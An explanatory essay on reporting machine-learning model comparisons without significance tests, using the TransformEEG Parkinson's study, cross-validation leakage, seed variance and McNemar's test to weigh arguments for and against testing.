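# Reporting machine-learning model comparisons without significance tests: arguments for and against

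## What it means to say that one model is better

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples how to do a task, such as telling diseased cells from healthy ones. Researchers judge a new model mainly by comparing it with older ones. They run every model on test data that was kept out of training, score each one (often by accuracy, the percentage of cases classified correctly) and rank the models in a table. Often the authors' own model comes first, in bold, with perhaps 86.4% to the runner-up's 85.7%, and they say that it outperforms the state of the art without reporting a significance test, the statistical procedure for judging whether chance alone could easily produce such a gap.

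*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical imaging. More than 80% set the top method in bold. The median gap between the two best methods was 0.01, or one percentage point, and the median test set for classification held 500 images. A one-point lead on 500 images is a difference of five images. Some researchers deliberately omit significance tests, as in TransformEEG, a 2025 study of Parkinson's detection from brain recordings that ranked eight models by summary scores alone.

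Whether a lead of five images is enough to call one model better depends on what "better" means, and it can mean at least three different things.

### Predictors, learning algorithms and tasks

Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, separates these claims using a taxonomy from Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998). For each claim, Williams sorts the parts of the experiment into fixed and random factors. A fixed factor is one whose particular values interest the experimenter, here the models. A random factor takes its values from a large pool, and the experimenter wants a conclusion that also holds for the rest of the pool.

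The narrowest claim is that one predictor beats another on one task. A predictor is a single trained model with fixed weights. Dietterich imagines a company that trains a blood-cell classifier once and installs it in every instrument it builds, so only that classifier's accuracy matters. The random factor is the choice of test cases, so a rival classifier might have scored higher on another 500 cells from the same source.

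Counting test cases takes care when many of them are similar. In one of Williams's worked examples, the predictors judge whether a mouse is visible in each second of video. The test set has 20,343 judgements, which come from 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. Because the seconds within a clip closely resemble each other, Williams averages within each combination and works with 176 cases.

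A learning algorithm is the whole procedure, including architecture and training, that turns a dataset into a predictor. A claim that one learning algorithm beats another on a task is about predictors that nobody has trained yet. In Dietterich's example, a mail program learns to recognize junk from the messages each user flags. Every user ends up with a different predictor, so the vendor has to choose between algorithms. In a comparison of algorithms, the training set is random as well as the test cases. So is the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as a neural network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Dietterich also counts mislabelled cases as a source of randomness, and these limit how low any algorithm's error rate can go.

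In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) modelled the whole benchmarking process and found that the sampling of data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) all markedly affect the results. A larger test set does not solve this problem, because a researcher who trains each algorithm once has still sampled only one training set. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh warn students that an error bar computed on the test set applies to one fitted model and does not show how well the method would do if someone ran it again on new data.

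I expect most readers of a paper on a new architecture to want to train it on their own data, so the relevant claim is the one about learning algorithms. Williams observes that researchers seem to examine that claim much less often than they compare predictors.

The broadest claim is that one learning algorithm beats another across tasks. Dietterich calls this perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning. To test it, researchers treat the datasets as a random sample of all the tasks to which someone might apply the algorithm, so the number of datasets limits the evidence, however many cases each one contains. Williams compares a graph neural network with a large language model at picking out the naturally occurring sentence from pairs of sentences that mix two languages. On Danish–English, only the graph network was right in 198 cases, and only the language model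 was right in 159. On Turkish–English, the language model led by 64 to 30. The graph network led on only four of the eleven language pairs, but a paper that tested only Danish–English would have concluded that it was the better system.

### Cross-validation, subject-wise folds and nesting

Researchers comparing learning algorithms would ideally have many independent training sets, but few do. A typical case is electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and whose datasets seldom include more than a few dozen people, or a hundred at most.

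Cross-validation is the usual way around the shortage. The researcher divides the data into parts, called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set once. Each division into training and test data is called a split. Ten folds give ten scores per algorithm, but the scores are correlated because any two training sets share most of their data. Dietterich also notes that each training set in ten-fold cross-validation holds only 90% of the data, so any conclusion about the algorithm trained on all the data assumes that performance changes smoothly with the size of the training set.

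How the data are split into folds can matter more than any of this. EEG researchers cut each recording into short windows, and if they assign the windows to folds at random, windows from the same person end up in both the training and the test set. A network can then get the diagnosis right by recognising the person, whose diagnosis was in the training data. Subject-wise folds prevent this by keeping all of a person's windows together.

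Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025), in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, compared splitting data by window with splitting it by person. They used recordings from 81 people with and without Parkinson's disease, cut into 8,608 windows. With windows assigned at random, three of four network architectures came close to 100% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on healthy people). With all of a person's windows kept in the same fold, the best architecture reached a median of 85.4% and the worst 53.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG* (2026), the score of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, fell from 90.0% to 65.6% when the data were split by person instead of by window.

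The mistake used to be widespread. In *Deep Learning-Based Electroencephalography Analysis*, Roy, Banville and colleagues (2019) found that only 22 of 108 studies meant to generalise across people had left whole people out of training. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS* (2026), a review of work on diagnosing autism from brain recordings, found several studies that still split their data by sample.

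Subject-wise folds leave one leak open. Researchers usually stop training a network when its score on a validation set no longer improves. If they then report the score on that same set, they have picked the stopping point that flatters the result. Nested cross-validation uses separate people for the two purposes, by combining each outer test fold with several inner divisions of everyone else:

```
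81 people in 10 groups

Outer fold 1: group 1 is the test set
    The other 9 groups, re-cut into 10 inner folds:
      inner fold 1 for validation, the rest for training  -> score 1
      inner fold 2 for validation, the rest for training  -> score 2
      ... and so on to inner fold 10                      -> score 10
Outer fold 2: group 2 is the test set                     -> scores 11-20
... and so on to outer fold 10                            -> scores 91-100
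```

The researcher trains each architecture 100 times and gets ten scores for each test group. Nesting can change which model comes first. When Del Pup and colleagues left out one person at a time without nesting, a comparatively deep network called DeepConvNet came first on the Parkinson's task, with a median score of 100%. With nesting, ShallowConvNet, the smallest of the four networks, came first. A significance test on the scores obtained without nesting would have been affected by the same data leakage as the scores themselves.

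### Describing the scores and inferring from them

A researcher can use scores to describe what happened in this study, or to infer what a repeat of the study would probably show with new draws of every random factor. A bare ranking is a description. Oh (2026) makes the same distinction in *Position*, a critique of state-of-the-art claims, arguing that on benchmarks that combine several tasks, a better mean score establishes only that a model ranks first on average. Yet at major AI conferences, often more than 30% of papers mention the state of the art in their abstracts, and readers take the phrase to mean much more than ranking first on average.

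Suppose a researcher with plenty of data draws nine separate training sets, trains a new algorithm A and an older algorithm B on each, and measures the accuracy of every resulting model on one very large test set.

| Training set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (%) | 84 | 79 | 88 | 81 | 90 | 72 | 86 | 83 | 85 |
| B (%) | 82 | 80 | 85 | 80 | 88 | 75 | 84 | 85 | 84 |
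| A − B | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The mean is 83.1% for A and 82.6% for B, a lead of 0.56 points before rounding. The median, the middle score when the nine are ranked, is 84% for both. The interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, is 5 points for both, from 81 to 86 for A and from 80 to 85 for B. The minimum is 72% for A and 75% for B. On these nine pairs of scores, A therefore leads on the mean, ties on the median and trails on the minimum.

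Inference needs some measure of how far the lead would move in a repeat. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole study many times. For the mean of n independent values, researchers estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the values by √n. They do best to apply this to the paired differences, the bottom row of the table. Williams explains why with a simple model of a score:

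z_ij = μ + α_i + β_j + ε_ij

Here μ is the overall mean, α_i the effect of algorithm i, β_j the effect of training set j, and ε_ij the remainder. Both algorithms did poorly with training set 6, so its β is low. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same training set cancels β_j and leaves α_A − α_B plus noise. In the example the differences have a standard deviation of 2.07, so the standard error of the lead is 2.07/√9 = 0.69 points, which is larger than the lead itself. A researcher who ignored the pairing and treated the rows as unrelated would get a standard error of 2.19.

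A significance test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that the two models perform equally well, and rejects it when the data would be sufficiently unusual if the hypothesis were true. Dietterich's null hypothesis for learning algorithms is that two algorithms trained on a randomly drawn training set of fixed size have the same error rate on a randomly drawn test case. The simplest test for the table is the sign test, which uses only the winner of each column. If neither algorithm is better, the winner of each column is like the toss of a fair coin. A won six of the nine columns, and the probability that nine tosses give a split at least as lopsided as six to three is 260/512, or 0.51.

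That number is the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. It is easy to misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. As Christodoulou and colleagues point out, it can't be that, because the calculation already assumes the null hypothesis.

By convention, many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below 0.05. Seven wins out of nine would give a p-value of 0.18 and eight would give 0.039, so A or B needs at least eight wins. If the algorithms are equal, a researcher will still see a split at least that uneven 3.9% of the time and wrongly declare a difference, which is a Type I error. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If A wins on three out of four training sets on average, the power with nine training sets is only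 30%. The p-value of 0.51 is therefore no reason to call A better and a poor reason to call the two algorithms equal.

A fuller description of the results cannot replace this step. Oh proposes three checks on a leading model that need no new experiments. The model should win on more than 60% of the datasets, its mean lead should exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the differences, and overturning that lead should require removing more than a fifth of the datasets. On ten public leaderboards, more than half of the comparisons among top models failed at least one check, so the checks do catch weak claims. But if the nine columns above were nine datasets, A would pass all three. It would win on 67% of them and lead by 0.27 standard deviations, and two of the nine would have to be removed before its lead disappeared. Nine flips of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 about half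 the time.

### How often papers report a test

Roy and colleagues reviewed 156 deep-learning studies of EEG and found that 19.9% used a statistical test to compare their models with baselines. Those studies appeared between 2010 and mid-2018, so the figure is dated.

The largest recent count comes from Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*. They searched high-impact biomedical journals from June 2020 to June 2025 for studies that used cross-validation, and found 1,875 that compared models' performance. Of these, 1,008 (54%) did not clearly apply a test or report a confidence interval, a range of plausible values around an estimate. Some compared only scores, and others described their procedure too vaguely to tell whether they had used a test or an interval.

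Significance tests are often rarer elsewhere. Among the MICCAI papers, only 13% of those on classification and 10% of those on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) used one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models and found statistical testing rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives the figure from that review as 16%, counting any uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results. In software engineering, *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found tests in 46 of 101 studies.

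Statistical testing has clearly become more common in research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews this research and reports that the share of studies without any test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Even so, only 24 of the SMOTE studies, about a third, gave standard deviations. The other counts come from different fields and use different definitions, so they cannot establish a general trend.

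Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) note in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* that the submission checklists of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and the ACL, the main association for language processing, now include an item on statistical evidence. But among the 80 papers on evaluation from 2022 to 2024 in their review, they found none that dealt with the reliability of significance tests or with choices such as thresholds and sample size.

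The NeurIPS item also accepts error bars or other suitable information in place of a test. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of models that predict the time until an event such as death, answers "yes" to the item. It declines to compute p-values because it makes several paired comparisons, and reports Bayesian intervals and probabilities instead. The surveys in the EEG, MICCAI and defect-prediction papers count only significance tests, so they would not distinguish such a study from one that only reports a table with one number in bold.

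## A study that ranked eight models without a test

TransformEEG is a neural network that predicts from 16 seconds of EEG whether a person has Parkinson's disease. In *TransformEEG*, Del Pup, Brun and colleagues (2025) compared the network with seven established ones, ranked it first and explained why they would report no significance test. Four of them had also worked on the earlier study of data partitioning, and the team used subject-wise folds and nested cross-validation to avoid the data leaks found in that study. They also published reruns in a supplement, so readers can check how stable the ranking is.

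### Data, networks and scores

The recordings come from four public datasets and cover 290 people, 140 with Parkinson's disease and 150 without. Three datasets contain patients and healthy people of similar ages, with averages between 63 and 71. The fourth consists of 60 healthy people with an average age of 20, who make up 40% of the healthy group. A network could therefore classify many healthy people correctly by detecting signs of youth, or quirks of one laboratory's equipment, without learning anything about Parkinson's. All eight networks could do this, so the problem probably affects the meaning of a 78% score more than the ranking.

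TransformEEG processes a window in three stages. First, small filters slide along each electrode's signal separately and condense the window into a sequence of tokens, each describing a short stretch of time. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then combines the tokens, and information from different electrodes mixes only at this stage. Finally, a small classifier turns the result into a probability of Parkinson's disease. Two of the other models, EEGConformer and ATCNet, also combine tokens the way a transformer does, but they mix the electrodes' signals in the first stage. Del Pup and colleagues reasoned that keeping the signals separate for longer could help a network generalise to new people.

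The researchers used ten outer and ten inner folds, so they trained each architecture 100 times and tested it on about 29 people each time. They summarised the 100 balanced accuracies by their median, their interquartile range and the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles. Every run in the main comparison used seed 42.

### The baseline ranking

These results are from before any refinement of the training. The medians are in percent, and the two measures of spread are in percentage points. ShallowNet is the same network as ShallowConvNet in the data-partitioning study.

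| Architecture | Parameters | Median | IQR | 1st–99th percentile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformEEG | 210,561 | 78.45 | 6.37 | 23.33 |
| ShallowNet | 57,441 | 77.72 | 8.95 | 29.90 |
| EEGConformer | 191,153 | 77.31 | 10.41 | 25.18 |
| EEGNet | 2,609 | 75.07 | 7.32 | 24.90 |
| EEGResNet | 1,337,665 | 73.76 | 9.53 | 27.68 |
| xEEGNet | 245 | 73.31 | 9.74 | 26.90 |
| DeepConvNet | 287,901 | 70.86 | 14.76 | 39.60 |
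| ATCNet | 146,629 | 69.02 | 8.98 | 28.71 |

TransformEEG has the highest median, 0.73 points ahead of ShallowNet, and the smallest spread on both measures. Its lowest score, 64.46%, is also the highest minimum of the eight models. Del Pup and colleagues write that the baseline results show the "superior generalizability" of TransformEEG on this task. That claim is an inference about a learning algorithm, because generalizability concerns people who have not yet been recorded.

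They rely less on the 0.73 points than this sentence might suggest. They call the medians of ShallowNet and EEGConformer comparable to TransformEEG's and emphasize TransformEEG's lower variability. Other performance measures support that reading. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, TransformEEG has a baseline median of 0.557 and an IQR of 0.088, while ShallowNet has a median of 0.555 and an IQR of 0.155.

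Two refinements raised the scores and narrowed TransformEEG's lead over ShallowNet. The first was data augmentation, which alters the training recordings, for instance by reversing them in time or blanking out parts of them. Each architecture used the combination of alterations that worked best for it in a search over 100 configurations. TransformEEG's median rose to 79.21% and ShallowNet's to 78.85%. The second refinement used the validation data to adjust the probability above which a network diagnoses Parkinson's. This raised the medians to 80.10% and 79.91%, a lead of 0.19 points. The gap in IQR widened, to 5.74 for TransformEEG against 11.00 for ShallowNet.

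With augmentation alone, 99 of TransformEEG's 100 scores were above 70%, which no other architecture matched. The remaining score was 64.5%, and Del Pup and colleagues point out that without this split the minimum would be 71.2%. Each test group yields ten scores, so nine other TransformEEG networks scored above 70% on the same people. The low score must therefore be partly due to how that network was trained, and not only to an unusually difficult test group. This is a reason to keep the score in the results, because a clinic that trained TransformEEG once could end up with such a network.

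### Reruns with other seeds and settings

In the supplement, Del Pup and colleagues repeated the whole baseline comparison with two more seeds. The last column gives the smallest IQR among the other seven architectures.

| Seed | TransformEEG median | ShallowNet median | EEGConformer median | TransformEEG IQR | Best rival IQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.33 | 77.49 | 76.79 | 6.28 | 7.32 |
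| 12 | 76.10 | 77.19 | 77.21 | 8.18 | 8.47 |
| 42 | 78.45 | 77.72 | 77.31 | 6.37 | 7.32 |

TransformEEG has the highest median only with seed 42, the seed used for the headline figures. With seed 1 it comes second to ShallowNet, and with seed 12 it comes third, behind EEGConformer and ShallowNet. Its median differs by 2.35 points between seeds 12 and 42, more than three times its headline lead over ShallowNet. Averaged over the three seeds, ShallowNet's median is 77.47% and TransformEEG's is 77.29%.

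The result for spread is much steadier across seeds. With every seed, TransformEEG has the smallest IQR and the smallest range between the 1st and 99th percentiles, although its IQR margin is only 0.29 points with seed 12. In the main text, Del Pup and colleagues state that the choice of seed does not influence their conclusions. This is true of their conclusion about variability, but not of which model ranks first by median. All three seeds also use the same 290 people, so their agreement cannot show that the smaller spread would reappear in a new sample of patients.

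A second set of reruns supports the same conclusion. To choose the window length and overlap, the researchers trained TransformEEG and ShallowNet with five lengths, from 2 to 32 seconds, and four degrees of overlap. Both architectures used the same augmentation throughout. ShallowNet had the higher median in all 20 combinations, by between 0.78 and 4.91 points, and TransformEEG had the lower IQR in all 20. The researchers settled on 16 seconds with 25% overlap as a good compromise between median and IQR. This was the combination in which TransformEEG's median came closest to ShallowNet's.

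*Neurocomputing* published a revised version of *TransformEEG* by Del Pup, Brun and colleagues online in November 2025, with the same headline figures. In a new passage in the introduction, they criticise recent studies of EEG networks for focusing on mean accuracy and neglecting variability across people and datasets. The reruns support this emphasis on variability better than they support the claim that the model has the highest median, a claim that still comes first in the abstract.

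The ranking also depends on the data. When Del Pup and colleagues used only two of the four datasets, with 81 people, TransformEEG's median fell to 72.09%, while ShallowNet reached 78.73%. TransformEEG came fifth of the seven architectures that learned anything (DeepConvNet did no better than guessing), and its IQR of 15.93 points was the third smallest. The researchers conclude that deep networks such as theirs need data from more people. They may well be right, but dropping two datasets also removed the 60 young healthy people, so the make-up of the sample changed along with its size.

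TransformEEG's 6.64-point deficit on the smaller sample deserves some of the same caution as its lead on the larger one, because each comes from a single seed. Del Pup and colleagues had used the same 81 people in the data-partitioning study, where they tried several seeds, each of which also reassigned people to folds. Changing the seed could move a median taken over 100 splits by several points. Under nested cross-validation, ShallowConvNet's median was 80.48% with one seed and 75.89% with another, and DeepConvNet's ranged from 53.28% to 65.12%.

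### Why the researchers reported no test

In the July 2025 preprint, Del Pup and colleagues explain at the start of the results why they did not use a test. They write that nested cross-validation produces more reliable estimates of performance but does not meet key assumptions of the tests for differences in variance, such as Levene's test and the Fligner–Killeen test. Both check whether two or more sets of scores are equally spread out. Levene's test compares how far the scores in each set lie from the centre of that set, and the Fligner–Killeen test compares the ranks of those distances.

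Both tests assume that the scores are independent, but an architecture's 100 scores are not, because their training sets overlap. For example, two networks with the same test group share about eight-ninths of the people in their training sets. A test that treats their scores as independent counts much of the same evidence twice. Del Pup and colleagues warn that this increases the risk of a Type I error and can lead readers to misinterpret the results.

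This reason fits the claim about the IQR, which concerns spread. It is less relevant to the claim about the highest median, for which a researcher would use a different test, of whether one architecture tends to score higher than another. The overlap between training sets would also be a problem for that kind of test, but the preprint doesn't name one.

The researchers refer to their data-partitioning study, in which Del Pup and colleagues describe the lack of statistical tests as one of two main limitations and defend it at greater length. They argue that overlapping training sets can lead a researcher to grossly underestimate how much a cross-validation result would vary. They add that many tests assume scores are normally distributed, and theirs are not. This is plain in the results from leaving out one person at a time. DeepConvNet's median without nesting was 100%, so at least half of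 its scores were at the maximum, and a quarter were below 90%.

Del Pup and colleagues also reject rank-based tests, which do not require normally distributed scores. These tests still require independent observations, and those for matched data require each score to be paired with another. Many scores in this study had no pair, because ordinary cross-validation gave one score for each test group and nested cross-validation gave ten.

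Dietterich and others had proposed modified versions of the t-test, which compares a mean difference with its standard error, to make it more cautious with cross-validated scores. Del Pup and colleagues object that these versions still assume normally distributed scores and are meant to compare different classifiers within the same cross-validation. They consider it more rigorous to describe the results thoroughly than to ignore violations of the test's assumptions and produce "optimistic and worthless p-values".

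Part of this argument does not apply to TransformEEG. The data-partitioning study compared validation schemes by measuring how each architecture's scores changed when the data were divided differently. The TransformEEG study compared eight architectures under a single scheme. All eight can be trained and tested on the same 100 splits, so their scores can be paired and the objection about pairing does not apply. Del Pup and colleagues also say that the modified t-tests are meant for comparing classifiers within one cross-validation. The remaining objections are the overlap, which those tests were designed to allow for, and the shape of the distribution.

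The two studies also differ in how much a test would have added. The jump in Parkinson's scores from splitting by window instead of by person was large. When Del Pup and colleagues left out one person at a time, nesting gave a higher median than the ordinary procedure for at most two of the 81 people, whichever architecture they used. A p-value would add little to differences that large and consistent. TransformEEG's lead of 0.73 points disappears with either of the other seeds, so readers would want some measure of uncertainty, whether or not it comes from a test.

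### Declining to test because a study is exploratory

Other researchers leave out tests without arguing that the tests would be invalid. Chen (2025), in *Hybrid Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Autism from Brain MRI*, compared two ways of telling autistic people from others by the structure of their brains. The data came from 1,112 people scanned at 17 sites. One model was a neural network that both extracted features from each scan and classified them. The other was a hybrid, in which a network extracted the features and a support vector machine classified them. Over five outer folds, the first model had a mean accuracy of 66% (standard deviation 4 points) and the hybrid 76% (standard deviation 3 points).

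Chen explains that formal hypothesis testing was not the focus of the study, which was exploratory and used a single dataset. The study relies instead on the size of the improvement and its consistent direction across folds. This reason concerns the aim of the research, so it would apply even if the folds were independent and the scores normally distributed. The reason given for TransformEEG is about whether the tests are valid, which would matter even in a large study meant to settle the question.

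It is reasonable to call a study exploratory if its conclusions are exploratory too. A ten-point improvement is worth following up, and it is far larger than the leads at the top of the TransformEEG ranking. But even if the hybrid won all five folds, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the conventional 0.05. Having only one dataset is a better reason to limit a claim to that dataset than to omit a test within it. Chen nonetheless concludes that separating feature extraction from classification "improved performance and reduced bias between diagnostic groups", which is a firmer claim than "exploratory" suggests.

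## The argument for testing apparent improvements

The argument for testing has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chance affects every score, through the choice of test cases, the split of the data and the seed.
2. A lead no larger than this chance variation is weak evidence that one model is better.
3. Readers cannot work out from two scores how large the variation is.
4. A claim that one model is better therefore needs a calibrated check against chance, meaning a check with a known rate of false alarms.

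A significance test is the most familiar check of this kind, though the conclusion leaves room for others, such as a confidence interval.

### How much scores vary by chance

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much scores varied by chance on five tasks: two in image analysis, two in language and one in predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. They changed one source of chance in training at a time, using 200 seeds for each. Scores varied most when they drew a new sample of the data. New initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, and reordering the training examples or repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as new weights did. Overall, the variation was about as large as a typical published improvement over the previous best result.

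Retraining can also change the scores of current language models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek, using three runs that differed only in the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a benchmark of 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured, and they had already built five more training corpora in pursuit of such effects. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. They point out that the low score looks more like an occasional failure than steady noise, but a researcher who trained the model once would not know whether that run was typical or a failure.

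A new seed can turn a gain into a loss. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of methods by which models improve themselves, tested one that uses majority votes among a model's answers. With one seed, the method gained 20 of 175 problems and lost 11. On the same problems, it gained 19 and lost 29 with a second seed, and gained 18 and lost 24 with a third. TransformEEG, which had ranked first by median, lost that place with either of two new seeds. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, cites several papers on language and vision in which extra seeds changed the ranking.

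Scores can vary between runs without any retraining, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The variation was largest on two competitions with only 30 and 40 problems. On the smaller one, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

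The variation is not always this large. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model with different seeds had a standard deviation of only 0.008 in loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. With so little variation, one run would be enough to detect a method that lowered the loss by 0.05. Chance affects all scores, but by different amounts, so researchers have to measure the variation for their own task and metric.

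Changing only the seed also misses part of the variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, another 100 questions of the same kind would typically change each score by about five points. Bouthillier and colleagues found a related problem with averaging many runs that differ only in their initial weights. Every run shares the same data split and hyperparameters, so averaging cannot remove any luck in those choices. Even on the task where this approach worked best, adding more runs never made the average more precise than the average of two runs in which everything varied.

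### Small leads and large leads

Even a small lead is some evidence, so a clinic that must install one of two models today, where both cost the same, should choose the one with the higher score, whatever the p-value. But a published claim of superiority also influences other researchers' work. In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) argue that lucky results misdirect follow-up research and waste people's time and computing power. They point to large replications in which many proposed improvements to the transformer, and many new optimizers (the procedures that adjust a network's weights), did not produce consistent gains. These failures show that the published evidence was too weak, but not that chance was the main reason for the failures.

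One objection to testing is that a large lead does not need it, which is sometimes true. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that other researchers had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Its accuracy on a set of 500 problems had risen from 64.3% to 79.4%. The standard deviations across three seeds were half a point or less, so a p-value would add nothing to this comparison.

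A lead that looks large can still be within the range of chance. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. On the 30-problem competition, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the three OpenRS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% over ten seeds. The base model that the developers had started from averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Whether a lead is large depends on how much the scores vary, so a researcher who skips the test because the lead is large still needs a rough estimate of that variation.

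### Why two scores are not enough

Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 test items. A gets 800 right and B gets 780, a lead of two percentage points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Items | 100 disagreements | 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 740 | 775 |
| Only A right | 60 | 25 |
| Only B right | 40 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 160 | 195 |

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the two middle rows. Items that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to A's lead. Let b be the number that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. As in the sign test, the null hypothesis makes each disagreement a fair coin toss, so b and c should be about equal. The test statistic measures how far apart they are:

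χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Dividing by b + c compares the gap with the variation expected by chance, because the difference between heads and tails in n fair tosses has a variance of n. In 1948, Allen Edwards proposed subtracting 1 to correct for the fact that counts change in whole steps, whereas the chi-squared distribution, which supplies the p-value, is continuous. If the models perform equally well, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time.

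With 100 disagreements, the statistic is 19²/100 = 3.61 and the p-value is about 0.06. With 30 disagreements, it is 19²/30 = 12.03 and the p-value is about 0.0005. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) recommends exact coin-toss probabilities when the counts are small. These are 0.057 for 100 disagreements and 0.0003 for 30, so the conclusions stay the same.

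A results table would show both cases as 80% against 78%. With those scores on 1,000 items, A and B could disagree on as few as 20 items or as many as 420, and the statistic could be anything from 18.05 down to 0.86. Readers who know the scores and the size of the test set therefore cannot work out the p-value unless they also know how often the models disagreed.

Wang offers a partial solution for language models. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the variance of the difference on a single question was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one model. In the example, this rule gives a standard error of 1.26 points, so a reader would find a two-point lead unconvincing. But the rule describes typical pairs and would mislead a reader about two very similar models. If the models disagree on only 30 questions, the standard error is 0.54 points.

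Pairing the answers also lets researchers detect smaller differences. Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. If the comparison ignores the pairing, one model must lead by about 11 percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.05. The required lead falls to about 8 points with pairing, and to 2 to 4 points if researchers also average over repeated answers.

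McNemar's test compares two predictors, not the learning algorithms that produced them. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, advises running each algorithm several times if the claim is about the algorithms. In the Greek experiment, the same learning algorithm produced both the predictor that scored 76.2% and the one that scored 68.7%. These scores average over three kinds of question, but if they were plain accuracies on 1,000 items, McNemar's statistic would be at least 9.9 however the errors overlapped. The test would then correctly report a difference between the predictors, but not one between learning algorithms.

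### Finding small losses in compressed language models

Companies often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for instance by storing their weights with fewer bits, and they want to know whether this has made the models worse. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which tests only for losses, with exact coin-toss probabilities.

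The test was first checked for false alarms. An uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model was rerun on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, and then under other hardware and software settings. Rounding errors alone changed whether the model was right on 1.3% to 2.8% of the questions. The test correctly flagged none of these versions.

When Kübler and colleagues used 8-bit numbers in the model's attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another, accuracy fell by 0.79 points from 42.4%. The drop had a standard error of 0.19 points and a p-value of about 0.00002. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.44 points and make the loss look much less certain. Anyone following an informal rule of ignoring drops of up to two points would have missed this loss.

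They also report detecting a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the evidence for it is weaker. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and they flag a model if any of the three is below 0.05. In the worst case, this rule could raise false alarms 15% of the time, although their simulations suggest a lower rate.

At the other extreme, a 4-bit version of the larger model fell from 57.2% to 17.7%. A drop of 39.5 points is obvious without a test, and the test could not explain it. The drop was much smaller when the researchers ran the model in different software, which suggested a bug in the original software.

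### How many published leads could be due to chance

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated how often chance could explain the top-ranked method's higher score in medical imaging papers from the 2023 MICCAI conference. For each paper, they calculated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first, which they call the probability of a false claim. It can't exceed 50%, because the first method did score higher. Of the 347 papers, 43 on classification and 131 on segmentation reported enough information for the calculation.

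The probability of a false lead was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. If these probabilities are right, the expected share of false leads is between 19% and 38% in classification and between 9% and 23% in segmentation. The researchers also estimate that supporting a one-point lead in accuracy takes a test set of at least 4,000 images, eight times the median of 500.

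The calculation depends on how often both methods were right on the same image, which the papers seldom report. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated this by running five architectures on 12 other medical tasks, where the median was 67% of images. That figure can be too low for accurate methods. Two methods that score 86% and 85% must both be right on at least 71% of images, so the researchers use 71% instead. This implies that the two methods never fail on the same image, which is unlikely because some images are hard for any method. It also makes the probability of a false claim as high as the two scores allow.

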